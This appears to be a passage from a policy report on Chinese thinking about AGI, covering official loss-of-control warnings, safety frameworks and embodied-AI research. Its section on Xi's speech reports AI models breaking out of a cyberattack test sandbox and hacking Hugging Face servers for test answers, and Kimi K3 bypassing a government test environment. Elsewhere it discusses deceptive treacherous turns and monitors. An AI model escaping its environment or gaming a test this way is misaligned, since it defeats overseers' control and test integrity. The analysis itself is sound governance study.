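The essay is still notable because of its authors' standing. Their university trains the PLA's most senior commanders and answers directly to the Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces. Hu held the rank of major general and designed the PLA's first large-scale computer wargaming system. But the essay appeared on page seven, in a column on intelligentized warfare that had already run more than 70 installments by April 2023. In an afterword, the editor warns that people who think they have covered 90 percent of the road to more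 capable AI may have only just passed 10 percent.

A country could face some of the same dangers without AGI. *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击* ("The Impact of AI in US Armaments on China–US Strategic Stability"), a 2025 paper by Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao in a Shanghai policy journal, argues that the United States is letting AI spread from conventional into nuclear weapons, which makes a pre-emptive nuclear strike and an arms race more likely. Ding and Jiang want China to improve its own AI forces and promote international rules. Five years earlier, Jia and Wang were far less worried about nuclear stability. Ding and Jiang blame the United States for the increased risk, whereas the dilemma Rong and Hu describe would face any country that built such weapons.

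### General AI as an American story

In January 2025 Zhu Songchun, the founder of BIGAI, gave an interview to Economic View, an outlet run by the state news agency China News Service. The full title of CSET's translation, *Song-Chun Zhu* (Yuan, 2025), describes the race to general AI as a struggle to control the narrative. Zhu argues that Americans present data, computing power and chips as barriers that other countries cannot overcome. In his account, investors believe this, so capital flows to the United States and the share prices of its technology companies soar. Firms elsewhere lose confidence, invest cautiously and innovate more slowly. American companies spend the extra money on research, which widens the gap and makes the original claim look more convincing.

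Later that month, DeepSeek's cheap and capable models alarmed American competitors and capital markets, as the Fudan philosopher Wang Xingfu (2025) describes in *AI 时代的技术突破与风险反思* ("Technological Breakthroughs and Risks in the AI Age"). The reaction gives this argument some support, because markets would react that way if share prices had depended partly on investors' belief that nobody else could afford to compete.

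The reaction does not show whether anyone can build general AI. British investors put money into railways in the 1840s on inflated promises, and many lost it, but the railways were built. Investment can also help a forecast come true. In Zhu's own account, the money pays for American research and widens the technological gap, so a country that dismissed general AI as a story could fall behind.

The interview with Zhu describes a coming "era of general AI" in which China can seize the initiative. CSET's translator rendered Zhu's term as "general purpose AI", in line with the 2022 reading by Hannas, Chang and colleagues. This translation fits Zhu's views poorly, because Yuan reports that Zhu thinks general AI must align with human logical thinking, notice for itself what needs doing, and act on its own values.

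Zhu mainly disputes the belief that computing power decides the outcome. Zhu would also gain if investors and officials agreed, because BIGAI works on an alternative that needs less data. The American advantage is at least partly real. Lin Junyang, who led Alibaba's Qwen team, said in January 2026 that American laboratories had ten to a hundred times as much computing power as Chinese ones. DeepSeek did more than any other Chinese company to cast doubt on the American story, yet its founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said its goal is AGI.

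### Replies to "super intelligence"

In September 2026 the US government gave Chinese writers a new example of how the naming of AI can be political, when its account of a summit between Xi and President Trump used "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Three days after the Chinese Foreign Ministry commented on the wording, Trump signed an order that made the new term standard in federal documents and gave officials 60 days to propose a legal definition.

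The foreign ministry did not dispute the US switch from "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence". A spokesperson said in Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026) that China "respects their choice of the term". The Chinese text, in state broadcaster CCTV's *美方用“超级智能”代替“人工智能”，外交部回应* (2026) ("US Replaces 'AI' with 'Super Intelligence'; Foreign Ministry Responds"), calls the American wording a *tifa*, which can mean any way of putting something, not only a fixed Party phrase. The spokesperson kept using 人工智能 (artificial intelligence) and suggested further talks as the technology developed.

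The reply therefore does not show whether Beijing thinks superintelligence is near. The ministry also had good reason to avoid a quarrel. According to the Hong Kong China News Agency (2026), the two governments had just agreed to hold an AI dialogue in November and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

The commentator Mei Yang (2026) argues in *从“人工智能”到“超级智能”* ("From 'Artificial Intelligence' to 'Super Intelligence'") that the United States is turning AI from a commercial industry into a national competition project. Mei accepts that large models are good at language, code and scientific work but thinks they still clearly fall short of superintelligence. Mei concludes that when a president writes an unrealized concept into official language, the purpose is political.

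Mei thinks the new term protects the industry. Many Americans worry about jobs, privacy and data centers' electricity use, and those worries could lead to regulation. The administration would treat today's AI as an industry to accelerate and "super intelligence" as a future risk to manage separately. But the order also applies the new name to today's AI, and Mei reports that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, now calls data centers "super intelligence factories". Using one name for both seems to blur the line Mei thinks Washington is drawing.

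Mei has better evidence for the claim about national competition. On October 4 the administration created a Super Intelligence Force under the director of national intelligence, with members from intelligence, trade regulation and defense research. It reports directly to the president, and Mei compares it to the cross-department leading groups that Beijing sets up for important tasks. Mei suggests that technology companies went along with the new language because a national priority brings them resources and lighter regulation. Mei describes superintelligence as a useful American story but treats the contest behind it as real, and expects the advantage to go to the country that first turns AI into national strategic strength.

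### AI as an ordinary productive technology

The journal 文化纵横 (Beijing Cultural Review) also responded to the renaming, reposting an article by the scholar Jiang Yuhao under the headline *特朗普用“超级智能”取代“人工智能”, 难掩AI发展最尴尬的三个真相* (2026) ("Trump replaces 'artificial intelligence' with 'superintelligence', but cannot hide the three most embarrassing truths of AI development"). ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) accordingly reported an attack on the renaming. However, the journal's editors added the link to Trump. Jiang's article sets out three paradoxes about why AI has done so little for most industries and workers.

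The productivity paradox goes back to the economist Robert Solow, who remarked in 1987 that computers were visible everywhere except in productivity statistics. Jiang cites a UN report which found that most firms made more productive by AI are in information technology. Jiang adds that without technology-related categories, the US economy would have grown at an annual rate of only 0.1 percent in the first half of 2025. That figure shows how much growth came from data centers and similar investment, but is weak evidence about how efficiently other firms work.

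Polanyi's paradox is that people know more than they can put into words. Software therefore replaces routine tasks, which someone can write down as rules, more easily than work that depends on judgment. Jiang argues that generative AI has not changed this, because companies use it mostly for repetitive work such as summarizing meetings. Factories also need control systems that behave the same way every time, but AI agents are probabilistic.

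One of Jiang's own examples is evidence against this view, because in a study of 5,172 customer-service workers, AI also made inexperienced and less skilled staff better at the job, which suggests that it passed on some of the know-how people usually pick up through practice. Jiang also claims that rapid technical progress will not solve the problem, but studies of how firms used earlier systems cannot establish that. In *作答人工智能发展的时代之问* ("Answering the Questions of the Times on AI"), Tang Shiqi (2026), dean of international studies at Peking University, thinks that AI already surpasses the strongest human brain in logic but lacks the kind of insight that goes beyond language. Tang is more cautious than Jiang about the future and leaves open whether AI will always lack this insight.

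The innovation paradox is that rich countries direct research toward saving labor, while developing countries have plenty of workers and need tools that make them more productive. In 文化纵横, Jiang uses the example of American machine tools in the 1950s and 1960s. One method recorded a skilled machinist's movements and replayed them, while another used programs that engineers wrote in advance. The programmed method prevailed because managers wanted control and the military, the largest customer, paid for it. Jiang thinks a few technology giants now steer AI in the same way, and recommends open-source models, shared computing and a role for workers in design.

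The Peking University economist Chen Yuyu (2026) is more optimistic about the technology but also doubts that it will cause explosive growth. In *翻译一本书只要半小时，为什么出版没有爆炸？* ("Translating a Book Takes Half an Hour, So Why Hasn't Publishing Exploded?"), Chen writes that AI can translate a book of more than a million words in under an hour, but publishers still have to buy rights, edit and find readers. Because the slowest steps set the pace of an economy, Chen rejects forecasts that AI will lift growth in advanced economies from about 2 percent a year to 10 or 20 percent.

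If Chen is right, the first country to build a much more capable system would not quickly outgrow its rivals economically. That would weaken Gao's claim about control of the future, which depends on strong AI's economic effects. Rong and Hu's argument could still hold, because a new weapon can change the balance of power without raising national income.

The official version of the ordinary-technology view is simpler. An August 2025 article in the People's Daily presented AI+ as a continuation of "Internet Plus", the 2015 program to spread the internet through the economy, and called both AI and the internet general-purpose technologies. Bequelin (2026), in *Shooting the Suns*, traces this outlook to Deng Xiaoping, who treated technology as a "productive force" in its own right. Bequelin thinks foreign readers miss this history because of the constant talk of an AI race. The outlook helps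 explain how Gao can describe AI as a prize in great-power competition and still spend most of an article on its uses.

### Signed commentary as evidence of policy

Gao's 2018 lecture to the Politburo is better evidence of access to China's leaders than of influence over them, especially if, as ChinaTalk argues, such sessions mostly broadcast views the leader already holds. At the next session on AI, two months after Gao's article, Xi made several of the same requests as Gao, including advanced chips and computing infrastructure, according to the official readout. Both were using established policy language, so the overlap is weak evidence that Gao influenced Xi. Xi did not repeat Gao's prediction about strong AI, which went beyond that language.

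In its political study guide for May 2025, the Beijing Institute of Technology (2025) required staff and students to read the account of Xi's remarks. It listed Gao's article as optional reading, alongside a philosophical essay on generative AI.

Gao's prediction and the comparison with Internet Plus appeared in the People's Daily six months apart, so neither can be taken as the newspaper's view, let alone the leadership's. The comparison is closer to actual policy, but readers know this only because the State Council issued the AI+ Opinions. Signed commentary is better evidence of the arguments that well-placed people can make in public, and that officials could adopt if they changed policy, than of official policy itself.

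The same caution applies to the PLA essay. Its translator concludes that it would be wrong to assume nobody at the very top thinks strategically about AGI. The essay weakens that assumption, but it is evidence only of what two professors at a leading military university thought and what the army's newspaper was willing to print. The translator also found no visible follow-up to Rong and Hu's essay. Military writers in 2025 and 2026 wrote instead about deploying DeepSeek, buying equipment and connecting AI to command and surveillance systems, none of which requires AGI.

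## Warnings about loss of control

A warning that people could lose control of AI is also a forecast of what AI will be able to do. Chinese scientists, standards bodies and Party writers have issued such warnings since before ChatGPT. The early ones were about machines that might exist in a few decades. By late 2026, official writers thought they saw the first signs of the behavior described in those warnings in existing models.

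### The engineering academy's article

A journal of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, which advises the government, published a detailed early warning about general AI. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) credits the article to computer scientists at Peking University and quotes its claim that if AI evolves to the point of an intelligence explosion, "the default result will inevitably be catastrophic".

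The scientists gave no date for this and reported little agreement among researchers. Some thought general AI was several decades away, others thought existing methods were fundamentally flawed, and mainstream academics did not regard general AI as a goal. The scientists' only estimate was that much more detailed study of human and animal brains might be possible within 20 years. That research could supply the design for a "neurocomputer" able to run general AI.

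They defined general AI to include consciousness and values, which makes it closer to what other Chinese writers call strong AI. They saw three sources of risk:

- **Models that nobody can explain.** If people cannot tell how a system reaches its results, they cannot check whether something has distorted its aims.
- **Unreliable algorithms and hardware.** Systems fail when designers overlook a case. A European rocket was lost because its software produced a number too large for the hardware to handle.
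- **Uncontrollable consciousness.** A conscious system could write its own rules of development, improve itself repeatedly and leave human understanding far behind.

They thought the turning point would come when computers could design intelligence without help, because machines would then replace people in AI research. They also doubted that early testing would give much warning, because a weak system may obey people only until it surpasses them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this a "treacherous turn".

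Their remedies included explicit limits on what a system may do, a separate monitor that interrupts suspicious actions, technical standards, built-in human values and international cooperation. They concluded that general AI should serve people passively and should not learn on its own initiative, which is hard to reconcile with their earlier advice to build it by teaching machines to "learn to learn". They still wanted research to continue, and asked for more people to be trained in the field and for a "controlled intelligence explosion".

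Wasil and Durgin looked specifically for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so their collection shows that some senior Chinese experts acknowledge these risks, but not how many do.

### Standards and safety frameworks

TC260, the national committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, issued security requirements for generative AI in 2024. Companies offering generative AI must watch for long-term risks and "treat with caution" any model able to deceive humans, self-replicate or self-modify (Wasil and Durgin's translation). The committee classed these abilities as long-term risks, so it presumably did not expect them in the chatbots it was regulating.

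In 2024, TC260 offered only advice about self-replicating models and gave companies no way to test for them. By contrast, it turned its concern about political content into a specific procedure: a company must suspend a user who enters illegal or "unhealthy" material three times in a row, or five times in a day.

The committee has also published three versions of an AI Safety Governance Framework, which is guidance and not law. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes the first two. The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) goes further than either of those.

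| Version | What AI might do | How close it is |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2024 | Obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and compete with people for control | A future possibility that nobody can rule out |
| 2.0, September 2025 | Make a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence, then gain resources, copy itself and seek power | Still a future scenario |
| 3.0, September 2026 | Develop at a speed and in a direction that people cannot foresee or control | Models already show a self-accelerating trend of recursive improvement |

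If capability rises gradually, regulators can respond to early signs of trouble, but the sudden leap that version 2.0 describes would require safeguards to be in place beforehand. Version 2.0 therefore added a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". An expert commentary on the regulator's website said the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

Version 3.0 makes the strongest claim about present capability, saying that self-improvement has begun. However, it names no model, cites no measurement, and asks only for "attention and vigilance". A page later, it calls promoting AI innovation the "first priority" (第一要务).

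### The AI-45° Law

Shanghai AI Laboratory has proposed the "AI-45° Law", a rule for how quickly safety should improve. Its director, Zhou Bowen, presented the rule in 2024, and he and colleagues developed it that December in the paper *Towards AI-45° Law*. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* includes Zhou among the scientists whose commentary may give clues to future Chinese policy.

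The law describes a graph with AI's capability on the horizontal axis and its safety on the vertical axis. A line rises from the corner at 45 degrees, so each step in capability along it comes with an equal step in safety. Zhou places today's systems below the line, where AI is more capable than it is safe. AI far above the line would be very safe, but Zhou thinks staying there would hold back development and industrial use. The law allows short departures in either direction as long as the long-run path follows the line.

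The laboratory proposes three layers of methods for improving safety, modeled on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "ladder of causation". The ladder rises from noticing patterns, to predicting the effects of an action, to imagining what would have happened otherwise.

1. **Approximate alignment.** Developers train a model to give answers that people approve of. The model learns the pattern of good behavior, but may not follow it in unfamiliar situations.
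2. **Intervention.** People or other programs can inspect the model's reasoning while it works, and step in to correct it.
3. **Reflection.** The system examines its own reasoning, considers what would have followed from a different choice, and corrects itself.

The paper then sets out five levels of trustworthiness, for perception, reasoning, decision-making, autonomy and collaboration. An AI that only recognizes images needs the first, while one that works unsupervised alongside people and other machines needs all five.

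The law's weakness is that safety and capability have no common unit, so a laboratory could make its own model appear to satisfy the law by choosing a convenient scale. The law would still sometimes require restraint, because capability work would have to wait if safety research stalled. The paper assumes that AGI is worth building and can be made trustworthy, but gives no date for it.

### Mythos and Xi's speech

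In 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, gave Beijing a more immediate problem. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes the reaction. In June Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu (Z.ai), predicted that China would have a model as strong as Mythos by the end of the year. In July Reuters reported that Chinese regulators were considering limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models. These reactions were about catching up with Mythos and protecting China's own models, and neither depended on AI having aims of its own.

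ChinaTalk's staff disagreed about what Beijing would do with a Chinese equivalent of Mythos. They considered an open release, a staged release starting with ministries and important companies, and the state keeping the model secret. Jordan Schneider, the newsletter's founder, put the chance of a staged release at 65 percent, while Irene Zhang thought secrecy was the most likely. These are guesses, but the state doesn't stop a laboratory from building the model in any of the three scenarios.

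On July 17 Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. According to ChinaTalk's translation, he asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and for AI that "always remains under human control". Two days earlier the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, had published a commentary titled *让技术永远成为人的工具* ("Let Technology Always Be a Human Tool").

ChinaTalk's introduction credits Xi with moving technical AI safety to the top of the policy agenda. Schneider suspects that Xi's Shanghai speech was partly for foreigners, like his 2017 defense of free trade at Davos, which Schneider contrasts with China's later economic coercion of its neighbors. TC260 and Party writers soon repeated Xi's language to Chinese readers, which suggests that the speech was not only for foreigners. But Xi had already asked the Politburo in April 2025 for monitoring, early warning and emergency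 response, and in Shanghai he did not say when AI might become hard to control. Safety was the second of his four proposals, after open, innovation-driven development.

Party writers soon had a real escape to cite. OpenAI had been testing how well two of its models could carry out cyberattacks, with some safety limits lowered and no direct internet access. The models broke out of the test environment, inferred that the model-sharing platform Hugging Face might hold material about the test, and hacked its servers. Zhong Yan's *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026) ("Who Takes the Blame if AI Gets Out of Control?"), published on *Qiushi*'s website on July 24, compares the models to a student who leaves the exam room to search the teacher's office for the answers.

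In Zhong's explanation, loss of control requires neither malice nor human-level intelligence. A system that keeps pursuing one goal with enough tools can combine thousands of harmless steps into something its designers never imagined. Zhong calls loss of control a real risk but insists that the answer is "by no means" to refuse to develop AI. Zhong also criticizes the United States for paying too little attention to safety in its policy. That criticism became harder to limit to the United States in August, when Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, bypassed a British government test environment, according to The Straits Times.

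### September's preparations

In early September three Anthropic researchers warned that AI could destroy humanity within the decade, and the company's chief executive called for slower development. The Global Times reported the warning prominently, and Cowhig (2026) translated the report in *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*. The newspaper then attacked the call to slow down as a Cold War tactic. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke (2026) argues in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that Beijing sees such calls as an attempt to hold China back.

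Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on September 13 about the dangers of AI. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that Chen listed six main risks, including one to the security of the political regime. Chen also named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as serious threats to China's critical infrastructure. He considered them dangerous because they were effective and foreign-owned. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) similarly argues that Beijing worries less about rogue machines than about people using AI to tear society apart.

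The most concrete preparations concern agents. In May, the cyberspace regulator and other agencies issued guidelines that require developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behavior by agents. The guidelines also require that users keep the final say over an agent's decisions. They list "operational loss of control" as a risk, which would cover an agent that deletes the wrong files as well as one that evades its owner. Unlike Anthropic, China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, though its standards let developers commission outside safety assessments.

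Framework 3.0 followed on September 14, at the opening of the national cybersecurity week, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) ("AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 Released"). It has a separate appendix on managing the risks of agents. These measures address systems that companies already sell and would be sensible even if AI never became much more capable.

### The Qiushi essay

Qing Yuan's *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026) ("How to Respond to the Real-World Challenges of Global AI Governance"), published in *Qiushi* on November 16, contains the strongest warning so far. Qing begins with AI's ability to "iterate autonomously". Advanced agents already show signs of continuous self-evolution, Qing writes, and traditional tests cannot predict the limits of what they can do, so regulators have to govern systems that keep changing.

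Qing then argues that the risks cross borders, and lists them from least to most severe. The first are deepfakes of politicians and AI-assisted attacks on city water and power systems. Next are military systems that shorten the time for decisions and could escalate a conflict by mistake. The most severe risks come from frontier models, which Qing says already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing warns that during an intelligence explosion (智能爆发), AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect, and might even threaten human survival. Qing concludes that countries must cooperate because none can contain such dangers alone.

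The phrase 智能爆发 can mean either "intelligence explosion" or a looser "intelligence burst". The blogger jacquesthibs (2026) notes in *Trump on superintelligence* that some Chinese readers take it in the looser sense, which could describe just the current rapid progress. Qing's remarks on self-evolution favor the stronger reading, but Qing does not explain the term, describe a feedback loop, or use the less ambiguous 智能爆炸, whose last two characters mean a literal explosion. The warning about human survival is the same under either translation.

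According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative an outlet. Qing's essay could instead be read as expressing the journal's own view and announcing no change of policy, and nothing in it contradicts that reading. Qing cites Xi for the general principles of AI governance but not for the sentence on human survival.

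*Qiushi*'s website repeated the warning word for word on November 27 in a shorter version of the essay. This shows that the journal's editors stand by the warning, but it is not independent evidence of what the leadership thinks. Diplomacy may also explain the essay's timing. Xi met Trump in Shenzhen three days after it first appeared, and Trump then said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. An essay arguing that no country can manage AI alone would have supported China's position at that meeting.

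Qing's remedies are mild compared with the danger. They include shared safety tools, red lines, room for companies to experiment, and cooperation that starts with less sensitive subjects such as disaster relief and climate warnings. Qing does not ask anyone to slow down, and closes by comparing AI to a swift horse that people must learn to ride well.

### Fear of losing control and belief in AGI

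People can fear losing control of AI without expecting AGI soon. The Peking University scientists feared a catastrophe from machines that might be decades away, while Zhong was worried about existing agents, which were far from human-level at most things. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences sees the main danger in superintelligence rather than AGI. In an interview with China Daily, Zeng described AGI as an information-processing tool at or near the human level. Superintelligence, Zeng said, would be a life-like entity with its own consciousness and would be harder to control.

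Someone can also expect AGI soon without being especially afraid of it. Chinese companies now talk openly about recursive self-improvement, though jacquesthibs's impression is that they believe in AGI but not superintelligence. Executives who expect AI to reach roughly human level and stay there would have less reason to fear an intelligence explosion.

The change in official language between 2024 and 2026 is better evidence about timing than the warnings themselves. TC260 moved from describing a possibility it could not rule out to describing a trend it said had begun, and *Qiushi* published a similar claim two months later. Officials and Party writers had evidently become more willing to say publicly that AI is improving itself. They still did not forecast when human-level AI would arrive, and their wording would be justified even if a model only helped write its successor's code.

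### Whether the warnings slow development

No warning from an official body or Party journal between 2024 and 2026 included a call to slow AI development. According to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), the prevailing view among policymakers is that AI is a powerful but governable technology. People who hold that view will spend more on governing AI but have no reason to spend less on building it. Chen's September essay called for both "healthy and orderly development" and a "comprehensive security barrier", as quoted in Hengesbaugh's *Why runaway AI development does not serve China's interests*.

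Recent model releases fit this pattern. ChinaTalk found no sign of close government scrutiny when Zhipu released GLM-5.2 after Mythos, or when Moonshot released Kimi K3. Limits on foreign access would hurt companies that want customers abroad and make it harder to give models away, but a laboratory could still train its next model.

Safety can also become a selling point for Chinese AI. Chen and Gu's *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (2026), a Global Times feature on Xi's conference speech, lists rules that balance development and security among the reasons for confidence in Chinese AI, alongside chips and factories. It also quotes Zhang Jianzhong, the founder of the chipmaker Moore Threads, who calls computing power the cornerstone of AI "development and governance". If Chinese officials accept this view, warnings about losing control of AI become another reason to buy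 Chinese chips.

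## Scientists who look beyond language models

The official warnings of 2026 were mostly about large models and the agents built on them. Several of China's best-known AI scientists doubt that such models can become general AI by themselves. Some think a machine has to set its own goals, others that it needs a body, and others that it should work more like a brain. Many also named things they said language models could not do, and by late 2026 the models had done some of them.

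### Zhu Songchun's theory of agents

Zhu, the founder of BIGAI, compares language models to parrots, which can imitate many words, and general AI to a crow, which works out for itself how to get what it wants. The comparison appeared in the journal *Science* in March 2025, in a feature supported by BIGAI and Peking University. The full text is in BIGAI's *Science杂志报道中国科研团队AGI突破* ("Science Reports a Chinese Team's AGI Breakthrough").

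Zhu's theory describes any agent by three components, C, U and V. C is the cognitive architecture, meaning the modules of the agent's mind and the connections between them. *A Mathematical Formulation of AGI in the (C, U, V) Framework* (He, Fang and colleagues, 2026) treats each module as a mathematical function. U is a set of functions for the agent's abilities, or how well it understands its surroundings and acts in them. V is a set of functions for its values, or what it prefers. Each agent is a point in a space of possible agents and moves through that space as it learns. For example, a chess program would have great ability at one thing and a single value, winning, while a small child has modest abilities at many things and values that often conflict.

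The framework can describe a language model as easily as it can describe a child, so it doesn't by itself show that language models are a dead end. Zhu's case depends on further requirements in *The Tong Test* (Peng, Han and colleagues, 2024), which Zhu co-wrote: AGI must handle infinitely many tasks, set tasks for itself, share human values, understand cause and effect, and have a real or virtual body.

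They argue that a general system must be able to do infinitely many tasks, because if 100 tasks are too few, so are 101, and so on for any number. The same reasoning would prove that no number of grains makes a heap of sand. The argument does support the weaker requirement that a general system should cope with tasks its designers never listed.

To generate such tasks, the paper defines a task as a start condition and a target condition. In "fill the cup", the start is every state of the world in which the cup is empty, and the target is every state in which it is full. Irrelevant features, such as the color of the table, can take any value. Formally, T = (φ_initial, φ_target), where each φ is the set of states s whose relevant features have particular values, f_i(s) = t_i. A computer can vary the features and values to produce as many tasks as a tester wants.

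The ability to set its own tasks is the biggest difference between this kind of AI and chatbots, which wait for a request. Peng and colleagues imagine a household robot that finds a crying baby on the floor, or a hundred-dollar bill beside a spilled cup of coffee. Nobody has told the robot what to do, and no list of rules could cover every such case. In the paper's account, an agent's values determine its goal, and its knowledge of cause and effect narrows down the ways to reach it. For example, a hungry monkey that wants bananas but cannot jump two meters climbs the tree instead.

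An agent that chooses its own tasks is also harder to control. The Peking University scientists who warned of an intelligence explosion wanted general AI to serve people passively and not learn on its own initiative, which is nearly the opposite of Zhu's design. In 2023 the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell asked how people could keep such agents in check. Zhu proposed starting them in a "cage" and gradually allowing them more abilities and values as they prove safe. Peng and colleagues also want systems outside the agent to restrict the tasks it sets itself.

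Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025) infer in *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* that built-in values appeal politically because they could ease the leadership's fear that large models will undermine Party rule. Peng and colleagues base their five levels of value, from survival to the good of the group, on the work of Western psychologists such as Abraham Maslow. They want agents to follow society's values rather than those of any one organization, but they do not settle who decides what society values.

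### Tong Tong and the Tong Test

BIGAI demonstrates the theory with Tong Tong, a simulated girl who looks three or four years old. In remarks published by Geopolitechs, Zhu explained how the institute enlarged her world. At first it was a tabletop with toys to pick up, move and stack. She then got a room to walk and dance in, and later a three-bedroom apartment with a washing machine, where parents, grandparents and a younger brother, Tian Tian, joined her. The institute next added a kindergarten and then a town, where she had to go back and forth between people to find out who was responsible for a stray cat. The early worlds taught her about objects and her own movements, and the later ones about other people.

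Zhu made a much larger claim in March 2024, when he said that Tong Tong had "the complete neural and value system" of a child of three or four (quoted in Global Times, *China to chart AI exploration path aligned with national reality*, 2024).

The Tong Test is meant to make such claims measurable. It rates agents on five abilities (vision, language, reasoning, movement and learning) and on values, with five levels for each. Clearing a table, for example, might need level 2 in vision and values and level 3 in movement and reasoning. An agent gets a separate score in each of the six areas, based on the level of the hardest task it can complete.

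Examiners test an agent's values by giving it no instructions. They might leave a cup on the edge of a table and see whether the agent moves it somewhere safer. The test doesn't show why the agent moves the cup, because an agent that had only seen many recordings of people moving cups would do the same as one that cares about safety.

Peng, He and colleagues (2026), in *人类智能启发的通用人工智能发展阶段测试* ("A Test of the Developmental Stages of General AI Inspired by Human Intelligence"), tried to match AI models' scores to children's ages. They collected 333 usable questionnaires from parents of children aged three to six, who rated their child on 124 behaviors. The team then chose eight household tasks and tested four multimodal models on them in a simulated home. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and one each from Alibaba and ByteDance. Each model attempted each task ten times and could score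 up to ten points per attempt.

Six-year-olds averaged more than 50 out of 100 on every task. Some models did about as well as the children at packing a suitcase, but the models scored around 30 at choosing a gift, tidying a table, counting objects and working out what buttons do. They did even worse at building with blocks, solving jigsaws and cleaning a room.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the children did not take the same test. Their scores came from their parents' opinions, while researchers graded the models' performance. The team also left out tasks that are easy for computers, such as counting to ten, because they reveal little about a machine's stage of development. That is reasonable if the aim is to find weaknesses, but a test that omits what machines do best cannot measure a machine's overall mental age.

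Newer models did no better on a related set of tasks. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models in *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models with Daily Composite Tasks in Home Environments* and found that they performed poorly at handling objects, understanding space and dealing with people. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro has the highest average on the leaderboard in BIGAI's *Artificial General Intelligence Evaluation System*, at 24.53. It scored 68.1 at choosing gifts but only 5.0 at jigsaws and 3.3 at understanding buttons. The top five are all commercial models, so the leaderboard doesn't support Zhu's claim about Tong Tong.

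On a second leaderboard in BIGAI's *General Testing*, OpenAI's o3 model came much closer to human performance at household tasks than it had on the first. This leaderboard uses tasks that software generates to suit each simulated home. People averaged 74.74 and o3 scored 67.70, compared with its 22.88 on the first leaderboard.

Goertzel, who popularized the term AGI, thought the Tong Test was reasonable but said in Mindplex's *The Tong test for AGI* (2023) that it tests "human-capable AGI" rather than AGI in general. An intelligence that developed in an entirely unhuman way could fail it.

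In *圣杯战争* ("The Grail Quest"), the philosophers Xue Shaohua and Liu Xiaoli question the goal of making AI both embodied and general, which they describe as paradoxical. This is presumably because a body suits its owner to particular surroundings, so an intelligence that depends on a body will only do well in some environments. They would settle for machines with "local" world models that are general within one kind of environment.

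### Learning through interaction

Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, who pioneered the study of embodied AI in China in the 1980s, describes a longer route that starts with language models. According to Qian, Zhang expects AI to reach general intelligence through three kinds of interaction:

1. Language models interact with people.
2. Agents interact with virtual worlds.
3. Embodied AI interacts with the physical world.

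At each stage, the system depends less on people to tell it when it is wrong. A chatbot learns that an answer was bad when someone says so. An agent that writes a program can run it and detect a crash, and a robot can detect that it has dropped a cup. Zhang objects to research that treats thinking as separate from the body and its environment. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) quotes an article in which Zhang wrote that people also need to learn and make decisions "through interaction with the physical environment".

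Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University, who lectured the Politburo in April 2025, has a similar idea of AGI. In Zheng's view, processing data is not enough, and a machine must also sense its physical and social surroundings, act on them and adjust as they change. In July 2025 Zheng added that AI should be driven by intentions. A system given a broad objective would break it into tasks, act, and use the results to improve its own behavior. This would give AI less independence than Zhu wants, because a person could still supply the objective.

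Qian calls Zheng's lecture the most direct example of such ideas reaching the top leadership. Like Gao Wen's 2018 lecture, though, it is stronger evidence of access to the leaders than of influence on them.

*China's Embodied AI* collects similar statements from many other scientists. Tan Tieniu, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, calls embodied intelligence "the only way" for AI to keep developing. In October 2024 the national standards library issued a guide that grades embodied systems in five stages, the last of which is AGI. Hannas and colleagues expect that a system that checks its beliefs against the world will make up fewer facts, and that networked robots will share what each one learns. They concede that giving AI a body does not automatically lead to AGI, and that much of this research may simply produce better robots.

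### Copying more of the brain

Researchers in brain-inspired AI think the problem with large models is how they are built. Xu Bo, who directs the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, and the neuroscientist Pu Muming point out that artificial networks grow by adding more neurons, layers and connections, whereas a brain has many types of neuron, selective wiring and specialized regions.

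Xu and Pu also want to improve or replace backpropagation, the standard way to train a neural network. Backpropagation measures the error in the network's final output and works backward through every layer to adjust each connection, which takes a lot of computing. Brains seem to learn more locally. One alternative they suggest is to strengthen or weaken a connection depending on exactly when the neurons on either side of it fire.

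Zeng Yi, also at the Institute of Automation, is building a general AI platform from spiking neural networks. Units in these networks send brief pulses whose timing carries information, instead of passing on numbers as in an ordinary network. A unit doesn't have to send a pulse at every step, which could save a lot of electricity. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* lists a 2023 paper from Zeng's group on a spiking network that models what other agents are thinking to cooperate or compete with them. Another paper on the list, from Xu's group, describes a way to reduce catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones.

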